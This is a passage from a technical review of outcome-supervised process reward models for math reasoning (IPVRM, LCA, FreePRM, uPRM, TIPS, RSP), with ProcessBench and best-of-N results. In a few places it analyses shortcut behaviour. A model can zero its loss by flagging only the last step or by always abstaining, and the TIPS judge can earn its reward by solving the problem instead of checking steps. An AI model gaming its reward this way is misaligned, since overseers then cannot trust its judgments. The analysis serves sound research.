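|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, whole prefix | 23.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, current step only | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, current step only | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, current step only | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, current step only | 30.0 | 38.3 |

IPVRM did better with every starting model, but its lead shrank to 3.4 points with the largest. Without the margin, F1 with Qwen3-0.6B was still 37.0, so the margin isn't the main cause of the improvement. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labelling every prefix, because IPVRM also uses a different $\beta$ and divides by length.

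Scoring the current step works better than scoring the whole prefix, even though IPVRM trains the prefix score. This is probably because a prefix of a hard problem has a low chance of success even when every step is correct. A threshold on that chance would flag a correct first step, whereas an error should lower the chance from one prefix to the next.

Best-of-N results improved less. The average rose from 25.1% to 28.1% with Qwen3-0.6B and from 46.7% to 46.8% with Qwen3-8B. Gao, Chen and colleagues then varied the weight of early and late prefixes in the loss. With Qwen3-0.6B, more weight on early prefixes raised F1 from 39.1 to 40.1 but lowered best-of-N accuracy on MATH500 from 45.2% to 43.1%. More weight on late prefixes lowered F1 to 37.2 and raised accuracy to 46.5%. So even with identical labels, a designer has to choose between locating errors better and picking right answers more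 often.

The rewards of individual tokens remain very weak evidence of those tokens' value. The researchers stopped solutions at random points, tried each of the five most likely next tokens, and let the policy finish from there. Across 2,500 such continuations, the correlation between a token's reward and whether the answer was correct was only 0.02. A high correlation was not to be expected, because one completion per token is a noisy measure of its value and few single tokens decide a solution, but the result is still a reason not to judge a single token by its reward.

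In reinforcement learning, adding IPVRM's rewards to checked answers gave 16.3% with Qwen3-0.6B and 36.3% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 15.2% and 34.4% for PRIME. Also updating the probabilities of likely tokens that the policy didn't choose raised IPVRM's results to 16.7% and 37.7%.

Updating the reward model during training was harder than PRIME's results suggest. When Gao, Chen and colleagues updated IPVRM on the policy's new solutions without precautions, its accuracy soon fell towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model. They attribute this to unbalanced labels, since most solutions to easy problems are right and most solutions to hard ones are wrong. The updates stayed stable when they gave more weight to the rarer outcome for each problem and shifted the decision boundary according to the problem's difficulty.

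## Locating the first error from outcomes or without labels

An implicit PRM is trained on log-probability ratios, and its loss doesn't account for the fact that one mistake can spoil a solution. Jia and colleagues build this fact into the training of an ordinary step classifier with Learnable Credit Assignment (LCA), which also needs only a check of the final answer. LCA assumes that a chain of reasoning is only as good as its worst step, so a failed solution must contain at least one error.

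### A failed solution as a bag of prefixes

Multiple-instance learning is a family of methods for classifying the members of a group when only the group as a whole is labeled. For example, a label may indicate that a tissue slide contains diseased cells but not where they are. The group is called a bag and its members are called instances. A bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive.

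In LCA, the bag is a solution, the instances are its prefixes, and "positive" means wrong. If the final answer is right, LCA treats every prefix as correct. If it is wrong, at least one prefix must be wrong. Every extension of a wrong prefix is also wrong, so the hidden labels of a failed solution are a run of zeros followed by a run of ones, and the model has to infer where the ones begin.

This rule also creates a problem that doesn't arise with tissue slides. The last prefix is the whole solution, so it is wrong whenever any prefix is. A model can therefore fit all the training labels by scoring only the last prefix.

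Jia and colleagues give a short example from ProcessBench. The task is to count the ways to seat six German, five French and three Italian delegates in a row with each nationality sitting together.

| Step | Content | LCA's error probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The three groups can be arranged in 3! = 6 ways. | 0.14 |
| 2 | Within the groups there are 720, 120 and 6 arrangements. | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6 × 720 × 120 × 6 = 3,104,400 | 0.99 |
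| 4 | The final answer is 3,104,400. | 0.99 |

The product in step 3 should be 3,110,400. LCA locates the error, although its training data never said where any error was.

### How the model learns which step to blame

Let $p_t$ be the model's probability that the prefix up to step $t$ contains an error. LCA combines these into one probability for the solution:

$$\hat p = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j} e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

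The training loss is the cross-entropy between $\hat p$ and the outcome. Prefixes that look wrong get more weight in $\hat p$, and the temperature $\alpha$ controls how much more. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, $\hat p$ approaches the highest $p_t$, and as $\alpha$ grows, it approaches the average $p_t$.

The choice of $\alpha$ determines what the model gains by flagging each step. These are the losses on the delegates solution for three sets of error probabilities:

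| Error probabilities, steps 1–4 | Maximum | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 1$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 1.39 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (the true labels) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the maximum, a model that flags only the last step already has zero loss, which explains why the researchers' early version ended up judging only that step. Its F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench rose at first and then collapsed. With the weighted sum, flagging step 3 as well as step 4 lowers the loss, but also flagging the two correct steps lowers it further.

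Successful solutions counteract this. Suppose another four-step solution shares steps 1 and 2 and reaches the right answer. At $\alpha = 1$, fully flagging those two steps lowers the loss on the failed solution by 0.31 but raises it on the successful one by 1.31. Flagging these correct steps therefore lowers the total loss only if they lead to more than about four failures per success. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the threshold is about 750 failures per success.

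Jia and colleagues prove that for a low enough temperature $\alpha$, the loss is lowest when every prefix has its true label. The proof assumes a limit on how much more often correct prefixes appear in failed solutions than in successful ones. It also requires $\alpha$ below 0.5, but their main experiments use $\alpha = 1$, which gave the best F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench. At that value, no prefix can have more than 2.7 times the weight of another, so the method is closer to averaging the prefix scores than to taking the lowest one. Higher values of $\alpha$ improved results on the two Olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench and worsened them on grade-school problems.

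The training code treats the weights as constants when it computes each update. Otherwise, training on a failed solution would mostly raise error probabilities that were already high and could lower the others, so an early wrong guess would reinforce itself. In a test on PRM800K solutions, treating the weights as constants raised F1 from 62.5 to 64.3.

### Results against Math-Shepherd, PQM and the implicit PRM

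Jia and colleagues trained all four kinds of model on Math-Shepherd's solutions. LCA and the implicit PRM used only the outcomes, while the other two used rollout labels. Xie and colleagues found that rollout labels agree poorly with human labels, regardless of the number of rollouts.

| Method | F1, Llama-3.2-3B | F1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Best-of-N, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 21.8 | 27.8 | 53.8% |
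| PQM | 30.2 | 38.1 | 52.0% |
| Implicit PRM | 30.9 | 32.5 | 49.6% |
| LCA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 55.2% |

(The best-of-N figures are averages on MATH500 over three generators and N of 8, 32 and 64. A majority vote scored 50.2%.)

With the larger model, LCA's lead in F1 comes from the easier problems. LCA scored 65.7 on grade-school problems, compared with 55.7 for PQM, but only 19.9 on Omni-MATH, where PQM scored 24.5 and the implicit PRM did best with 25.1. LCA accepted 84.6% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 11.3% of the errors, so a stricter threshold might have helped. LCA used its classifier's predictions directly, while PQM and the implicit PRM had thresholds tuned on the MATH part of ProcessBench.

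LCA's best-of-N gain over Math-Shepherd is small but consistent, with LCA ahead in all nine combinations of generator and N. For LCA, Jia and colleagues scored each solution by the product of its step scores. Each step score already covers the whole prefix, so the last step's score would have been a more natural choice.

### FreePRM and the option to abstain

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, start from a cruder rule and copy the outcome to every step. All four steps of the delegates solution get the label 0, including the two correct ones. To limit the damage, the model divides its probability for each step among "right", "wrong" and a third option, the buffer, which lets it abstain. For a step labelled 0, the loss is

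$$-\log\big(p_{\text{wrong}} + \beta\,p_{\text{buffer}}\big),$$

where $\beta$ is 1 with probability $p_{\text{buffer}}$ and 0 otherwise. If the three probabilities for step 1 are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the loss is 0.92 when the buffer counts and 2.30 when it doesn't. Abstaining thus softens the effect of a wrong label. Without the random $\beta$, a model could reach zero loss by always abstaining. The last step has no buffer and counts three times as much as the others, because the outcome says most about that step.

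On the delegates solution, FreePRM's scores for "right" are 0.97, 0.99, 0.11 and 0.19, so it also locates the error. Its average F1 on ProcessBench is 53.0, compared with 28.9 for a PRM of the same size that the Qwen team trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels.

That result looks fragile. With a fifth of the training data, F1 was 49.1 when the last step had a weight of 3, but 34.3 with a weight of 1 and 35.9 with a weight of 5. Doubling the data lowered F1 to 41.7. Sun and colleagues also flagged any step whose score for "right" fell below 0.9, apparently because this threshold gave the best F1 on the test itself. In their table, the Qwen team's PRM trained on human labels is only 3.5 points ahead, but it used a different threshold and training procedure, so the gap doesn't measure how much the human labels help.

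### Inferring the position without outcomes

Gadetsky and colleagues use neither step labels nor known answers. They have a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, rate each possible position of the first error. To rate step 3 of the delegates solution as the first error, they insert a plus sign after each of steps 1 and 2 and a minus sign after step 3, then add up the log-probabilities the model assigns to these signs. This sum has the same form as the first-error likelihood in conditional reward modelling. They then use reinforcement learning to train a PRM called uPRM to choose positions that score highly.

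The language model reads about 13 marked solutions at once, so the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. If every solution is marked as having its first error at step 1, or every solution is marked as having no error, the marks are easy to predict and the score is high whatever the solutions contain. The method therefore subtracts a penalty when more than about three quarters of a group fall into these two categories.

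uPRM's average F1 on ProcessBench was about 48, compared with 37 when the same language model judged each solution separately. A right answer can't mislead uPRM about the steps, because the training never uses answers. But if the language model consistently overlooks some kind of mistake, uPRM will probably learn to overlook it as well.

### A judge rewarded only for its verdict

The highest scores come from a model that writes out its checks before judging. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) has a language model examine a solution, label each step, and then predict whether the outcome is correct. The reward depends only on this prediction, but training reinforces the whole response, so the model learns to check more carefully if careful checking leads to better predictions.

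With 3,200 solutions, this method (TIPS) raised the F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 60.3 to 85.2 and that of its non-thinking version from 63.8 to 77.7. An implicit PRM trained from the non-thinking version reached 26.7 on the same solutions and 41.5 with 197,000 solutions.

Both starting models could already locate many errors when prompted, so TIPS seems to sharpen an existing skill. The paper's theory doesn't explain why TIPS works so well for locating errors. It gives a lower bound on the information the written checks must contain about the step labels, but this bound can't exceed one bit, the information in a yes-or-no verdict. A response containing only "this solution is wrong" could therefore satisfy the theorem. Locating the first error can require more information, since a seven-step solution has eight possible first-error labels, which can require three bits.

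### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Suppose the solver in the seven-step worked example had tested both roots at the end and reported only 5. The answer would be right, so LCA would treat steps 4 and 6 as correct despite the sign error in step 4 and the bad factorisation in step 6. FreePRM would also label both steps correct, although the model could abstain.

To measure the harm, Jia and colleagues replaced some of the error-free solutions in a training set with flawed ones but kept the label "correct". Replacing 20% of them lowered F1 only from 64.3 to 62.0. This is reassuring for easy problems, but about half of the right-answer solutions to ProcessBench's Omni-MATH problems contain errors, well above the 20% tested. The test may also understate the harm because the flawed solutions came from PRM800K, where most solutions end in a wrong answer. Their errors probably resembled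 ones that were labelled as errors elsewhere in the training set. In practice, mislabelled errors are likely to be more systematic. If a model often guesses a formula that happens to work, outcome labels will repeatedly mark that kind of step as correct.

RSP, the method in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, includes a repair probability, so it can keep a low score for a wrong step and attribute a right answer to a later correction. That works for the coat example, where the correction is explicit. It works less well when the mistake never mattered or when two mistakes cancelled, because the text contains no real repair. The researchers also used outcome labels that another model had filtered to remove doubtful cases.

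A different weakness of TIPS is that the judge could earn the reward without checking any steps, by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. Fan and colleagues expect a model to improve less at locating errors whenever it can predict the outcome by a shortcut.

### Failures with several possible culprits

When a solution fails, the outcome doesn't show which of several doubtful steps was responsible. Suppose a model without repair assigns steps 2 and 5 a 30% chance each of introducing an error, and every other step a 0% chance. Given that the solution failed, the first error is at step 2 with probability 0.30/0.51, or 59%, and at step 5 with probability 41%. Training on the outcome raises the model's log-odds of an error by the same amount at both steps.

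If other solutions share step 2 and succeed, step 2 is probably fine. But on a problem that the solution-writing model never solves, every correct prefix appears only in failures. The outcomes are then the same as if the first step were always wrong, and the assumption behind LCA's proof fails. A PRM can still identify the correct steps from general mathematical knowledge or from similar steps in other problems, but the outcomes for this problem don't help. A person reading the solution can judge its steps without relying on outcomes.

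The connection between steps and outcomes is even looser for agents, which may take a bad action and still complete the task. TIPS improved the accuracy of locating first errors on a benchmark of agent runs by an average of 2.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the starting model, compared with 14 to 25 points of F1 on ProcessBench.

### How close they come to real first-error labels

Jia and colleagues compared LCA with a PRM trained from the same starting model on the same solutions, but with step labels. On PRM800K solutions, the two were close. On a dataset covering 14 subjects, including law and psychology, LCA had an F1 of 46.0 and the PRM had 49.5.

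However, the researchers derived LCA's labels in these two tests from the step labels, not from checking answers. They counted a solution as wrong if it had an error anywhere, even if its answer was right. The tests therefore show that a model can recover most of the information about where errors occur from reliable verdicts on a solution's reasoning. Answer checking gives less reliable verdicts, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method still lags behind PRMs trained on human step labels.

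In best-of-8, uPRM averaged 60.1%, level with a PRM that Gadetsky and colleagues trained with human labels, using the same starting model and solutions. This is weak evidence that the labels are unnecessary, because the PRMs all scored similarly on that test. The researchers accept that uPRM may be worse than the best supervised PRMs at locating errors. uPRM had one clear advantage in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to the end on its rewards, without the early collapse that the supervised PRM caused.

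The RSP experiments allow a more direct comparison, since the following models all started from Qwen3-4B:

| Method | Human first-error labels | Outcome labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | yes | no | 56.6 | 69.1% |
| Outcome copied to every step | no | yes | 37.6 | 73.9% |
| RSP | yes | no | 58.3 | 72.0% |
| RSP | no | yes | 56.2 | 74.2% |
| RSP | yes | yes | 65.8 | 74.4% |

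Using only outcomes, RSP located errors almost as well as an ordinary PRM trained on human labels. But the ordinary PRM was trained on only a fifth of PRM800K, so more human labels might have increased its advantage.

The researchers conclude that step labels remain particularly important for locating errors. Removing these labels from RSP lowered F1 by 9.6 points but best-of-N accuracy by only 0.2. Removing the outcome labels lowered F1 by 7.5 points, so outcomes contribute almost as much. But adding more outcome data doesn't seem to replace step labels. When the researchers increased the outcome data from one to nine times the amount of step-labelled data, beam search and reinforcement learning improved, while F1 stayed about the same.
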